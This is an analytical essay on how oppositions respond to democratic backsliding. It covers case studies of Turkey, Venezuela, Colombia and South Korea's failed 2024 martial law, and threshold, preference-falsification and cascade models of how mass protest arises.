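Voters found consistent critics no less credible when they belonged to the opposition, even though opposition politicians have more to gain from a false alarm. But they rated a member of the governing party who broke with his past loyalty more than a point less credible than one who had objected all along, although Van Lit had expected them to admire such a politician. Politicians who let early restrictions pass may therefore have more trouble convincing people that later ones are a threat, which gives a leader another reason to start small.

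## Why do opponents disagree about when and how to act?

People who dislike what a leader is doing often disagree about whether it calls for more than ordinary opposition. Somer and McCoy attribute much of this disagreement to regime uncertainty, which is doubt or disagreement about whether a government's actions threaten democracy itself or are ordinary policy. They divide people who want to defend democracy into three groups.

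Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and want stronger evidence before they go beyond ordinary opposition. Alarmists think the danger is imminent and want exceptional measures before it is too late. Strategic alarmists also see the danger but prefer to stay close to ordinary politics, because much of the public doesn't share their view or because they expect to lose an open confrontation.

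Somer and McCoy classify methods of opposition by whether they work through political institutions and whether they are normal in a democracy. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Normal | Extraordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutional** | Censure motions, court challenges, electoral alliances | Impeachment, recall votes, government shutdowns, party bans |
| **Non-institutional** | Consumer boycotts, strikes in one sector, protests about one issue | General strikes, election boycotts, civil disobedience, armed resistance, promissory coups |

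Cautioners accept only normal institutional methods, while alarmists favor extraordinary methods, both institutional and non-institutional. The two groups may therefore find no method they both support, even though both want to protect democracy. Strategic alarmists will use anything except extraordinary non-institutional methods, so they share some methods with each of the other groups. This should help them hold an opposition together.

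### Too early or too late

In March 2025, Democrats in the US Congress had to decide whether to force a government shutdown. The Trump administration was closing agencies that Congress had created and refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The Democratic leader in the Senate helped Republicans avoid a shutdown, which angered many in his party. By late January 2026, immigration officers had killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, and Democrats quickly united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy think the delay made it easier for Democrats to unite because more people had come to see a threat to democracy.

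However, opponents who wait for certainty may have fewer means of resistance left, as in the twenty-slice example. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding*, argue that normal institutional methods work best early, before the government has politicized the institutions and polarization has made every objection look partisan. But people are least convinced at that stage that democracy needs defending.

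Opponents who act early risk looking self-interested, because they are also competing for power. Drastic measures can alienate voters who see only a policy dispute. Dire warnings can also discourage the opposition's own supporters, who may see little point in voting if democracy is already lost. Turkish opposition politicians therefore tell the public that elections are winnable, while privately admitting how unfair the elections have become.

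Few oppositions have overcome these problems. In their earlier paper, Somer and McCoy count 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, but their list includes Nicaragua twice, so the total is 24. Only four regained their original level of democracy: Sri Lanka, Czechia, Guatemala and Poland. Of these, only Sri Lanka has maintained that level for more than five years.

Even a count of four recoveries may be too high, because the paper measures Poland's recovery from 2016, when its V-Dem score had already dropped to 0.59. Two months after the paper, Somer and McCoy gave Poland's score as 0.78 before Law and Justice took power and 0.65 in 2025, and no longer considered it recovered. However, democracy was still eroding in nine of the countries and had only recently begun to improve in six others, so the count is weak evidence of how many will eventually recover. In Hungary, one of the nine,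 voters ended sixteen years of rule by Viktor Orbán's party in April 2026.

### Turkey's package of 26 amendments

Turkey's 2010 referendum split people who all wanted more democracy. It followed a confrontation that began after Erdoğan's party, the AKP, won 47 percent of the vote in 2007 and tried to lift a ban on headscarves in universities. With the main opposition party's support, the chief prosecutor asked the courts to ban the AKP for violating the constitutional principle of secularism. The judges narrowly decided to cut the AKP's public funding instead. Cleary and Öztürk write in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* that many scholars and international institutions saw the case as a "judicial coup."

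In 2010, amid rumors of a second attempt to ban the party, the AKP proposed 26 constitutional amendments. It lacked the votes to pass them in parliament, so it put them to a referendum in which voters had to accept or reject all of them together. Most were uncontroversial, such as a right to collective bargaining for civil servants, but several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists.

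Many pro-democracy voters supported the package of amendments under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes." Somer and McCoy call them cautioners, because they judged each amendment separately and concluded that the good ones outweighed the bad. Alarmists saw the changes to the courts as part of a pattern that included partisan appointments and polarizing rhetoric. Some of them wanted a general strike or a boycott of the vote. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping this would reduce polarization and keep the government on a democratic path. They also knew from polls that most of the public was content with the government.

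The package passed by a wide margin, and Erdoğan later used his influence over the courts to prosecute his opponents. The alarmists had been right about the danger, but a boycott might not have worked, because unless a referendum requires a minimum turnout, a boycott only removes votes against the proposal. The earlier attempt to ban the AKP was also an alarmist measure, and it gave the government a good argument for changing the courts. Cleary and Öztürk concede that Erdoğan might have tried to control the courts anyway, but they doubt that he could have won such broad support without the attempted ban.

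### Venezuela from 2002 to 2015

Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, argues that Hugo Chávez's opponents wasted their considerable initial power by trying to force him out. The opponents won a third of the seats in the legislature in 2000, and defections raised their share to 48 percent by 2002. Half of the Supreme Court's twenty justices supported them. They also had allies in the army and the state oil company, and controlled most of the private media.

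In November 2001, Chávez issued 49 decrees that, among other things, weakened private control of land and increased his control of the oil company. Business leaders, the largest union federation and media owners organized marches calling for his resignation, and these marches led to the failed coup of April 2002. His approval rating rose from 35 percent in February to 45 percent in June. By September, he had demoted, fired or retired about 200 officers, partly because of what the coup had revealed about their loyalties.

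That December, the opposition called a two-week general strike, then extended it indefinitely to force Chávez to resign. The strike cost the economy about 4.5 billion dollars in two months before it faded. Chávez replaced some 18,000 oil company employees with loyalists, and the opposition lost its ability to supervise how he used the company's money. As oil prices rose, he spent more on social programs and became more popular. The opposition had been strong enough before the strike to press for early elections, but afterward it had to settle for a recall vote, which the constitution already allowed.

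The opposition lost the recall vote in August 2004 and alleged fraud, then struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. In 2005, it withdrew from the legislative elections at the last minute, hoping to discredit Chávez. Polls suggested that it could have won about 30 percent of the seats, but the boycott left it with none. Opposition legislators had previously spent more than a year delaying a bill to take over the Supreme Court. After the boycott, the average time the legislature took to pass a government bill fell from 217 days to 37.

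For the next decade, some opponents favored boycotts while others wanted to defeat the government at the polls. In 2007, they defeated a referendum that would have greatly strengthened the executive, but a second one in 2009 allowed Chávez to run for reelection indefinitely. The opposition parties finally agreed on joint candidates in 2015 and won a supermajority in the legislature. Somer and McCoy attribute this to the parties' experience with boycotts and to a threat that was by then unmistakable.

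Venezuela's opposition united too late to save the country's democracy. By then the government controlled the army and the courts, and the country became a full autocracy. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse*, Gamboa says the 2024 election showed that an opposition can win a vote even under a highly authoritarian government, but that winning does not guarantee a transition to democracy.

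### Do extreme tactics speed up the breakdown?

Gamboa argues that oppositions hurt their own cause most when they try to end a presidency early by going outside institutions. They lose legitimacy and give the leader an excuse to remove them from positions they still hold. She contrasts Venezuela with Colombia, where President Álvaro Uribe also tried to weaken the courts and congress and to stay in office longer. His opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in congress, but used them to delay his plans.

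When Uribe's supporters proposed a referendum to let him run for a third term, opposition legislators demanded roll-call votes on almost everything. The referendum bill took from August 2008 to September 2009 to pass congress. Meanwhile, the legislators collected evidence that its backers had broken campaign finance limits. The Constitutional Court used this evidence to strike the bill down three months before the election, which left Uribe no time to try again.

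Colombia's opposition also used a boycott successfully. An earlier referendum, which would have reduced the size of congress, required a minimum turnout. Opponents urged voters to stay home, and most of the proposals failed. Unlike the Venezuelan boycotters, they were trying to stop a particular measure, under rules that made abstention count against it.

In their comparison of five countries, Cleary and Öztürk call opposition radical if it tries to remove a leader by non-electoral means, even through a court, as in the Turkish case against the AKP.

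| Country and period | Opposition behavior | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1999–2009 | Radical from 2002 | Chávez established authoritarian rule |
| Turkey, 2002–2017 | Radical in 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | Erdoğan established authoritarian rule |
| Thailand, 2001–2006 | Radical in 2006 | The army overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra |
| Bolivia, 2006–2019 | Mostly moderate until 2019 | Evo Morales resigned under pressure from protesters and the army |
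| Ecuador, 2007–2017 | Moderate | Democracy survived |

When protesters in Ecuador chanted for President Rafael Correa to go, the opposition mayor Jaime Nebot told them they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa lost support in an economic downturn and did not run in 2017. His chosen successor then restored term limits and reversed some of Correa's media restrictions.

Alarmists can reply that moderation often lets erosion continue. Cleary and Öztürk warn that an opposition can give up democracy bit by bit without resisting. In Bolivia, voters refused to abolish term limits in 2016, but a court let Morales run again. Turkey's main opposition party long avoided boycotts and civil disobedience, and won major local elections in 2019 and 2024. Somer and McCoy report that the government then arrested the mayor of Istanbul and nearly twenty other mayors, and that in 2026 a court removed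 the party's leader. Gamboa, in *How Oppositions Fight Back*, accepts that moderation depends on strong support for democracy at home and abroad, and cites El Salvador as a country where democracy eroded rapidly without that support.

The case against radical tactics also has a selection problem. Oppositions may choose these tactics because democracy is already in serious trouble. Cleary and Öztürk find that oppositions tend to become radical after the leader wins a second major election, when the leader is stronger and waiting for the next vote looks less promising. If democracy then collapses, the tactics may be partly a result of its earlier decline.

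Gamboa partly answers this by noting that, in his early years, Chávez was less popular than Uribe and faced an opposition with more seats. Venezuela's opposition was therefore not weaker than Colombia's, so weakness does not explain why it turned to a coup. But Chávez had already gone further than Uribe. A body appointed by his constitutional assembly had dismissed legislators and judges, so his opponents had more reason for alarm and less reason to trust the courts.

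Cleary and Öztürk count the irregular removal of an elected leader as a democratic breakdown, so a coup counts against radical tactics whether it fails or succeeds. This is reasonable for Thailand, where years of instability followed a coup and the army took power again in 2014, but it means the definition partly determines the conclusion. The opposition is also rarely a single actor. The officers who attempted a coup in Turkey in 2016 belonged to a religious movement that had once been allied with Erdoğan. The opposition parties opposed the coup that same night, but Erdoğan still used the attempt to justify jailing some of their politicians.

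The sequence of events within Venezuela is stronger evidence than the comparison between countries. The coup led directly to the purge of the army, and the boycott led directly to the opposition losing every seat in the legislature. This makes a good case that failed attempts to oust a leader deprive an opposition of its remaining power. It is much less clear that a moderate opposition would have saved Venezuela's democracy.

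Somer and McCoy decline to say which methods are best, because the answer may depend on the country and on the leader's strength and intentions. They suggest that agreeing on how serious the threat is may matter even more than judging it correctly. This is plausible if divided opponents undermine each other, but agreement isn't always enough, since Turkey's opposition parties lost the 2023 presidential election after uniting behind one candidate.

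### When radicals help and when they hurt

Some opponents protest whatever the government does. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov, 2026) models how such opponents affect protest against emergency measures, such as pandemic restrictions. The leader and the opposition know whether the emergency is real, but citizens don't. A dictatorial leader can use the restrictions to take power permanently unless the opposition calls a protest and citizens join it. A moderate opposition calls a protest only when it thinks doing so is worthwhile, while a radical one always does.

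Suppose restrictions in a real emergency benefit citizens by 2, and a dictatorship would harm them by 10. If the leader is dictatorial with probability *μ*, accepting those restrictions is worth 2 − 10*μ*. Citizens are better off accepting them if *μ* is below 0.2 and protesting if it is above.

If *μ* is 0.05 and the opposition is certainly moderate, it can protest only when there is no emergency. Only a dictatorial leader would impose restrictions then, so citizens know to join the protest. Even a dictatorial leader therefore waits for a real emergency before imposing them. This equilibrium disappears if the opposition might be radical, because it would then protest in real emergencies too. Citizens would no longer learn anything about the leader from a protest. If emergencies are common enough, citizens may give the leader the benefit of the doubt and stay home, which lets a dictatorial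 leader impose restrictions at any time.

If *μ* is 0.3, citizens will join any protest, even in a real emergency. A moderate opposition may still hold back because protesting is burdensome, but a radical one won't. Suppose a well-meaning leader gains 2 from necessary restrictions and loses 3 if a protest overturns them. The leader will impose them only if the chance of facing a radical opposition is below 2/5. Above that, no leader imposes restrictions, so citizens go without protection in real emergencies. At this level of suspicion, they prefer that to the risk of dictatorship.

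Jelnov and Senkov illustrate the two situations with Russia and Ukraine. In 2001, few Russians yet saw Putin as a dictator, and many distrusted the liberal opposition. Its protests against the takeover of the news channel NTV drew only 5,000 to 10,000 people. In Ukraine in 2013, President Viktor Yanukovych already had a poor reputation on the rule of law when he suspended preparations for an agreement with the European Union. The opposition parties were openly hostile to him, but hundreds of thousands of people joined the protests that followed, and he fled Kyiv in February 2014.

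The examples fit the model only loosely. Jelnov and Senkov infer citizens' level of suspicion from general accounts of the period, and Ukraine's protests began before the parties started organizing them. The model also treats citizens as one person who decides whether to join, so it can't explain how so many people in Kyiv came to expect others to turn up.

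## How can mass resistance appear suddenly after years of quiet?

A crowd of hundreds of thousands, like the one in Kyiv, can form without everyone expecting the others to come, because people don't have to decide at the same moment. A few go out first, and others see them and follow. A protest can become huge this way even if most of the people in it would never have started it.

### A hundred people in a square

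*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) describes each person by a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest even if no one else does. Thresholds depend on what people stand to gain and lose, so a teacher with tenure will probably strike sooner than one without it.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to riot, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still riots, but nobody joins.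 A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The same reasoning applies to peaceful protests.

In general, if *r* is the share of people taking part in one period and *F*(*r*) is the share with thresholds no higher than *r*, then participation in the next period is *F*(*r*). Participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which happens at 1 percent in the altered crowd.

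The table adds two more crowds to Granovetter's.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Number who protest | Number who protest if one more person becomes willing to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 for everyone | 0 | 1 |

Nobody protests in either of the last two crowds, but the one with an average threshold of about 50 is a single person away from a mass protest. Members of the other crowd are readier to protest on average, with an average threshold of 20, but none of them will join until 20 others have.

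Chance also affects whether resistance starts and spreads. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 percent of these crowds would have nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent would have one person who starts and nobody who follows. Two cities with equally angry residents could therefore have very different histories of protest.

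The example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Real people sometimes get carried away or lose their nerve. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds mobilized almost completely and the rest failed to mobilize. When people had an average 3 percent chance of departing from their thresholds, every crowd eventually mobilized, because someone always joined before their threshold was reached and kept the protest growing. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. Arresting the first few protesters may therefore stop a protest in a village or a ministry but not in a capital city.

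### Why a country close to revolt can look calm

Granovetter does not explain where thresholds come from. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) derives them from a conflict between what people think and what is safe to say. People gain rewards and avoid punishment by siding with the larger camp, but they dislike pretending. Publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one is called preference falsification, and it causes more discomfort the further apart the two are. When choosing which side to support publicly, people ignore their own effect on who governs, because one person has almost none.

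A simple version of the model shows how this produces a threshold. Let *x* measure how much someone privately wants a new regime, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to oppose the government openly. Supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) to her, and opposing it is worth *S* + *x*. The first term in each sum is the reward for having company and the second is the satisfaction of being honest. She joins the opposition if

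*S* + *x* > (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), or *S* > 1 − *x*.

If *x* is 0.7, she joins once she expects more than 30 percent of people to do so. If the government then becomes half as good at rewarding loyalty and punishing dissent, which halves the term (1 − *S*), her threshold falls to about 7 percent, although her opinion of the government has not changed. This may be why revolts sometimes follow a relaxation of repression. Kuran points out that the shah of Iran had given the press more freedom and opened some political trials to the public before the revolution of 1978–79.

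Rising discontent lowers people's thresholds for joining a revolt, but it doesn't start one if everyone is still waiting for someone else to act first. Kuran cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence.

He compares hypothetical countries in which nobody openly opposes the government. In one, opposition takes off only if people come to expect more than 50 percent of the public to join. In another, everyone joins once people expect just over 20 percent to do so. An observer couldn't tell these countries apart by counting protesters. The government would have trouble too, because the people it most needs to hear from have good reason to flatter it.

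Minor events can therefore trigger mass resistance. On the day Russia's February Revolution began in 1917, people in Petrograd were queuing for food, a factory had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were wandering the streets, and women were marching for Women's Day. The combined crowd brought down the monarchy within four days. Soldiers have thresholds too, and the regiments that were supposed to control the crowd fell apart when they met it.

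Kuran shows convincingly that major revolutions surprised well-informed people. A CIA study in September 1977 called the shah's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected the shah to survive. The evidence that Iranians had been hiding their views is weaker, since much of it comes from what they said after the revolution, when it was prudent to claim they had always opposed the shah. Kuran acknowledges that after a regime falls, people say they lost faith in it earlier than they did.

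### What people learned from the crowds in Leipzig

In the autumn of 1989, East Germans gathered in Leipzig on Mondays after prayers at St. Nicholas Church. The fixed day and place served as a focal point, so nobody had to announce the gatherings. Estimates vary, but commonly cited figures put the crowds at several thousand in late September, about 70,000 on October 9, more than 100,000 a week later and several hundred thousand by early November. On October 9 many feared a massacre, but the security forces did not shoot. The party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9. The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall* describes a movement whose greatest ambition had been to make East Germany live up to its own ideals.

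In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, held between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each protest made public some of what people had privately known about the regime. In her theory, a crowd's effect depends on how it compares with what people expected. A crowd of 70,000 shows that opposition is larger than people thought if they expected 10,000, but it is a sign of weakness if they expected 200,000. People also learn much more from seeing a cautious neighbor protest than from seeing habitual dissidents do it.

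In Kuran's account, a large crowd mainly makes it safer for people to say what they already think. Lohmann argues that it can also change what they think, because a large turnout suggests that the government is worse than they had realized. Both processes would make crowds grow from week to week, so attendance figures alone can't show which occurred.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objects that Lohmann's model makes unrealistic assumptions and lacks empirical input. He infers from 1990 surveys that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, they may have joined out of optimism before the crowds were large enough to justify it. But the surveys took place after the regime had collapsed, when protesters could easily have remembered being more confident than they were.

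The crowds were only part of what was happening. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* gives equal prominence to the waves of people leaving illegally for the West, and the Soviet Union made no move to rescue the government. The growth of the Leipzig crowds fits a cascade very well, but it could also be explained by people simply noticing, week by week, that the police were not shooting.

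### Why a stolen election is different from a court reform

People can see a crowd together, but they usually learn about each other's discontent in private. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed why that may not be enough to make them protest, even if they learn a lot. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan live around a courtyard, in that order. Each will protest if at least three of the four do, and each knows only how the two next-door neighbors feel. Ada knows that she, Ben and Dan are all willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know how Dan feels, because they don't live next door to each other. For all Ada knows, Cleo supports the government, in which case Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ada, and would stay home. The others face the same uncertainty, so all four stay home although each knows that enough people are willing.

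If Ada, Ben and Cleo had met in one room and told each other how they felt, they would have had common knowledge and all three could have gone. A public event can create common knowledge among millions of people at once.

Small steps toward autocracy rarely create such an event. They also spread anger out over time. Suppose that a government plans twenty measures, each of which would make a different five people in a town of 100 protest on their own, and that everyone else would join a protest of 20. If the government introduces one measure every few months, it will face five protesters each time and never more. If it introduces four on the same day, 20 people will go out and the other 80 will follow. The measures and the people's feelings about them are the same in both cases. (The example assumes that people go home between measures. A movement that kept its members active would reach 20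 after the fourth one.)

Joshua Tucker argued in *Enough!* (2007) that major electoral fraud solves the coordination problem for a government's opponents. Someone who has to bribe an official or loses a job for political reasons usually suffers alone and at a different time from everyone else. A stolen election wrongs millions of voters on the same night. Each can expect many others to be angry enough to protest, which makes protesting less dangerous. Protest may also achieve more than usual, because a candidate who can claim to have won is ready to take office.

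Tucker developed the argument to explain the "color revolutions" in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, all of which followed disputed elections. In Ukraine, huge crowds occupied central Kyiv after the authorities declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner. The Supreme Court then annulled the result, and he lost the repeat vote. A blatant decree can have a similar effect. South Korea's declaration of martial law drew crowds to the parliament that same night.

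Fraud doesn't reliably bring down a government, however. In Belarus in 2020, hundreds of thousands of people protested against the official election result, but President Alexander Lukashenko suppressed the protests and stayed in office. The four color revolutions that Tucker set out to explain all succeeded, so they cannot show how often fraud leads to protest or how often protest works. Voters must also be able to tell that an election was stolen, which is easier with independent observers and exit polls.

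### Do people really follow thresholds?

These theories explain past surprises better than they predict new ones. Almost any uprising fits a threshold model after the fact, since one can always assume that thresholds were low enough. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world. That prediction has held up well, but it is a weak test of the theory, because revolutions would also be surprising if people's opinions changed quickly or if governments unexpectedly lost the will to shoot.

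Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. They also depend on the situation, so someone's threshold at the last protest may not apply to the next one. He says the model would be of little use if nearly everyone's threshold were either 0 or 100 percent, because behavior would then not depend on what others did.

He describes one attempt at prediction, in which David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds were related to women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold method did worse than standard statistics when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Even this qualified success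 would be hard to repeat with a protest, because people have reason to hide their intentions and the police are trying to change those intentions.

A more direct test is to tell people what others plan to do and see whether they act differently. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) did this with students at a Hong Kong university before the city's annual democracy march on July 1, 2016. A week before the march, students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the others did. On average they guessed 15.8 percent, close to the true figure of 17 percent, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks after it, they asked who had gone. The study was completed by 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong.

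Students who learned that more people were planning to march than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer were planning to march became more likely to go. If protest were mainly a coordination problem, the effects should have been the reverse. The students had not simply ignored the information, because it changed their expectations of turnout in the right direction.

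Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why expecting a large march could discourage students from joining. Students may have been free riding on others' turnout. They also believed that larger protests made both success and a violent crackdown more likely. And joining a small march shows friends more clearly how committed a student is.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that expecting others to turn out doesn't always encourage people to protest. But only 3 percent of the students went, about 37 people, so the result depends on very few decisions. The march was also an annual, mostly tolerated event in a long campaign, so anyone who missed it would have other chances. Cantoni and colleagues expect coordination to matter more in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. Erosion may produce both kinds of protest, first repeated marches against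 particular laws, where people are tempted to leave the effort to others, and then a confrontation over a stolen election, where they need others to join them.

Having protested before also seems to make people more likely to protest, for reasons that have little to do with hidden opinions. In another Hong Kong experiment, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. Small protests that achieve nothing at the time may therefore make later ones larger.

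### Measuring what people hide

Cantoni and colleagues also used a list experiment to measure preference falsification. They asked some students directly whether they agreed with a sensitive statement. Other students saw it in a list with several harmless statements and said only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The researchers then estimated how many people agreed with the sensitive statement by comparing these totals with the totals for a list without it.

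| Attitude | Agreed when asked directly | Difference when the list hid their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable view of the Chinese Communist Party | 92.3% | +2.0 points |
| Considers self Hong Kongese | 87.8% | −6.3 points |
| Supports independence for Hong Kong | 46.5% | +5.7 points |
| Supports violence in pursuit of political rights | 21.6% | +17.3 points |

Only the last difference is statistically clear. The students openly admitted to views that Beijing detested, but almost half of those who supported violence seem to have hidden that support. People were apparently selective about what they concealed, at least in a city that still protected free speech fairly well in 2016.

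People under harsher governments may be hiding less opposition than outsiders imagine. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 percent of people supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of what ordinary polls showed. This counts against the idea that most Russians were secretly waiting for a chance to oppose him, though it doesn't show how firm their support was.

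A list experiment measures what people hide from a researcher, whereas Kuran's theory depends on what they hide from employers, neighbors and the police. Someone may tell a pollster that she dislikes the government and still praise it at work. Even a perfect survey of private opinion would not reveal her threshold, because her threshold also depends on her job, her friends and how dangerous she thinks the street will be that day.

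## Why did South Korea's martial law fail within hours?

Gradual erosion rarely gives a government's opponents one event that they all see at once. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol gave his opponents such an event when he declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on December 3, 2024. He withdrew the declaration six hours later. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classes the declaration as a self-coup attempt.

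### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon's conservative party held only 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. In his address, he accused the opposition majority of paralyzing the government with budget cuts and 22 impeachment motions against officials. He said martial law would eradicate pro-North Korean forces.

Lawmakers and citizens headed for the Assembly, where about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. At 11:25 p.m. the army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander. His first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own, and put the media under military control. Around midnight, more than 200 soldiers landed on the Assembly grounds by helicopter. Assembly staff had barricaded the main building, and when soldiers broke in through second-floor windows at about 12:45 a.m., the staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers.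 These times and numbers come from *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* by Yoomin Won, a law professor in Seoul.

The lawmakers were trying to use Article 77 of the constitution, which requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members request it. They needed 151 votes. At 1:01 a.m., all 190 members in the chamber, including some from Yoon's party, voted to lift martial law. Soldiers began leaving soon afterward. At 4:27 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply, and three minutes later his cabinet approved the decision.

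The soldiers had entered the building only about 16 minutes before the vote. The lawmakers had so little time that several things may each have been necessary for them to win, which makes it hard to say how much any one mattered.

### An act that was plainly illegal

The constitution allows martial law only in war, armed conflict or a similar emergency, and even then it does not let the president shut down the Assembly. South Korea was at peace, so people could see that Yoon had broken the rules without agreeing about his policies or guessing where the country was heading. Members of his own party joined the unanimous vote, which is good evidence for this.

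The Constitutional Court reasoned in a similar way when it unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, although it saw fault on both sides of the political dispute. Its ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), accepted that his complaints about the Assembly deserved political respect and criticized the Assembly for failing to seek compromise. But it found that only two impeachment cases were under way when he declared martial law, and that the disputed budget had not yet come to a final vote. Yoon argued that he had only meant to warn the public. The judges replied that the law does not allow martial law as a warning, and that he had in any case sent troops to obstruct the Assembly.

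The vote that night somewhat overstates how united lawmakers were, because 110 of them were absent. Soldiers and police blocked most of the absentees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*, but others stayed away by choice.

On December 4, 2026, an appeal court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). North Korea did not respond with an attack, which is partly why the declaration was obviously illegal. If North Korea had attacked, the declaration might have looked lawful, and some of the lawmakers and soldiers who opposed it might have hesitated.

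### One building and 151 votes

Article 77 also made the Assembly a focal point for Yoon's opponents, in the sense Weingast applies to constitutions, and set the number of votes they needed. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, immediately ordered all members to the main hall, The Korea Times (2025) reported. A flawed vote would have given Yoon a reason to ignore the result. When someone shouted that aides were fighting soldiers, Woo insisted on following procedure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seeing Fully Armed Soldiers in the National Assembly*.

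The 192 lawmakers from outside Yoon's party could win the vote without help from his side, even with 41 of them missing. A lawmaker deciding whether to climb the wall could therefore reasonably expect enough colleagues to get in to make the climb worthwhile. However, Yoon also knew where they had to meet, and he sent troops there.

The Assembly's vote was not enough on its own to end martial law in 2024. In 1952 the Assembly passed the same kind of resolution, and President Syngman Rhee ignored it. Won (2025) argues in *Testing Democratic Resilience* that the difference in 2024 was how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded. The comparison is imperfect, because South Korea in 1952 was also at war and much less democratic.

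### Cameras and memories

Television channels, YouTube streams and people with phones broadcast the confrontation live. Viewers could see soldiers breaking windows and knew that millions of others were watching. The cameras probably made soldiers more careful about using force. But Yoon's own broadcast was enough to bring the first lawmakers and citizens, who started gathering soon after it, more than an hour before the helicopters landed.

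Many South Koreans also knew what martial law could mean. It had last been in force from 1979 to 1981, and in May 1980 the army killed many civilians while crushing an uprising in Gwangju. Yoon's decree closely resembled those of that period. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* attributes the quick response to the country's long history of winning political change through street protest. This is plausible, but memories of the killings could also have kept some citizens at home.

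Memory may have mattered more to the people receiving orders. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that General Chun Doo-hwan had committed insurrection in 1980 by extending martial law and having troops occupy the Assembly building. The leader of an insurrection faces death or life in prison, and people who merely follow along can get up to five years. An officer outside the Assembly in 2024 therefore had a legal as well as a moral reason to hold back. The precedent did not deter Yoon, and there is little direct evidence of how many soldiers had it in mind.

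### Reluctant soldiers or a bad plan?

The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough lawmakers arrived. Soldiers were in the building by then or soon after, but they dragged nobody out of the chamber. The judges concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police." Won writes that soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly and some actively resisted.

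The judges' statement is the most authoritative one about the causes, but they made it to explain why the quick end of martial law did not make Yoon's conduct less serious, not to measure how much each cause mattered. Public resistance and soldiers' passivity are also hard to separate, because soldiers who might have cleared an undefended barricade may not have wanted to fight people defending it.

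The police leadership was not passive. According to the same ruling, police completely blocked access to the Assembly, and some members never got in. In December 2025 the court removed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, because he had "actively disrupted" the legislature's work (Newsday, 2025). Cho has since said that he deeply regrets not actively opposing his orders. He may have obeyed while many officers at the walls did no more than they had to, but the court rulings do not establish how many did so.

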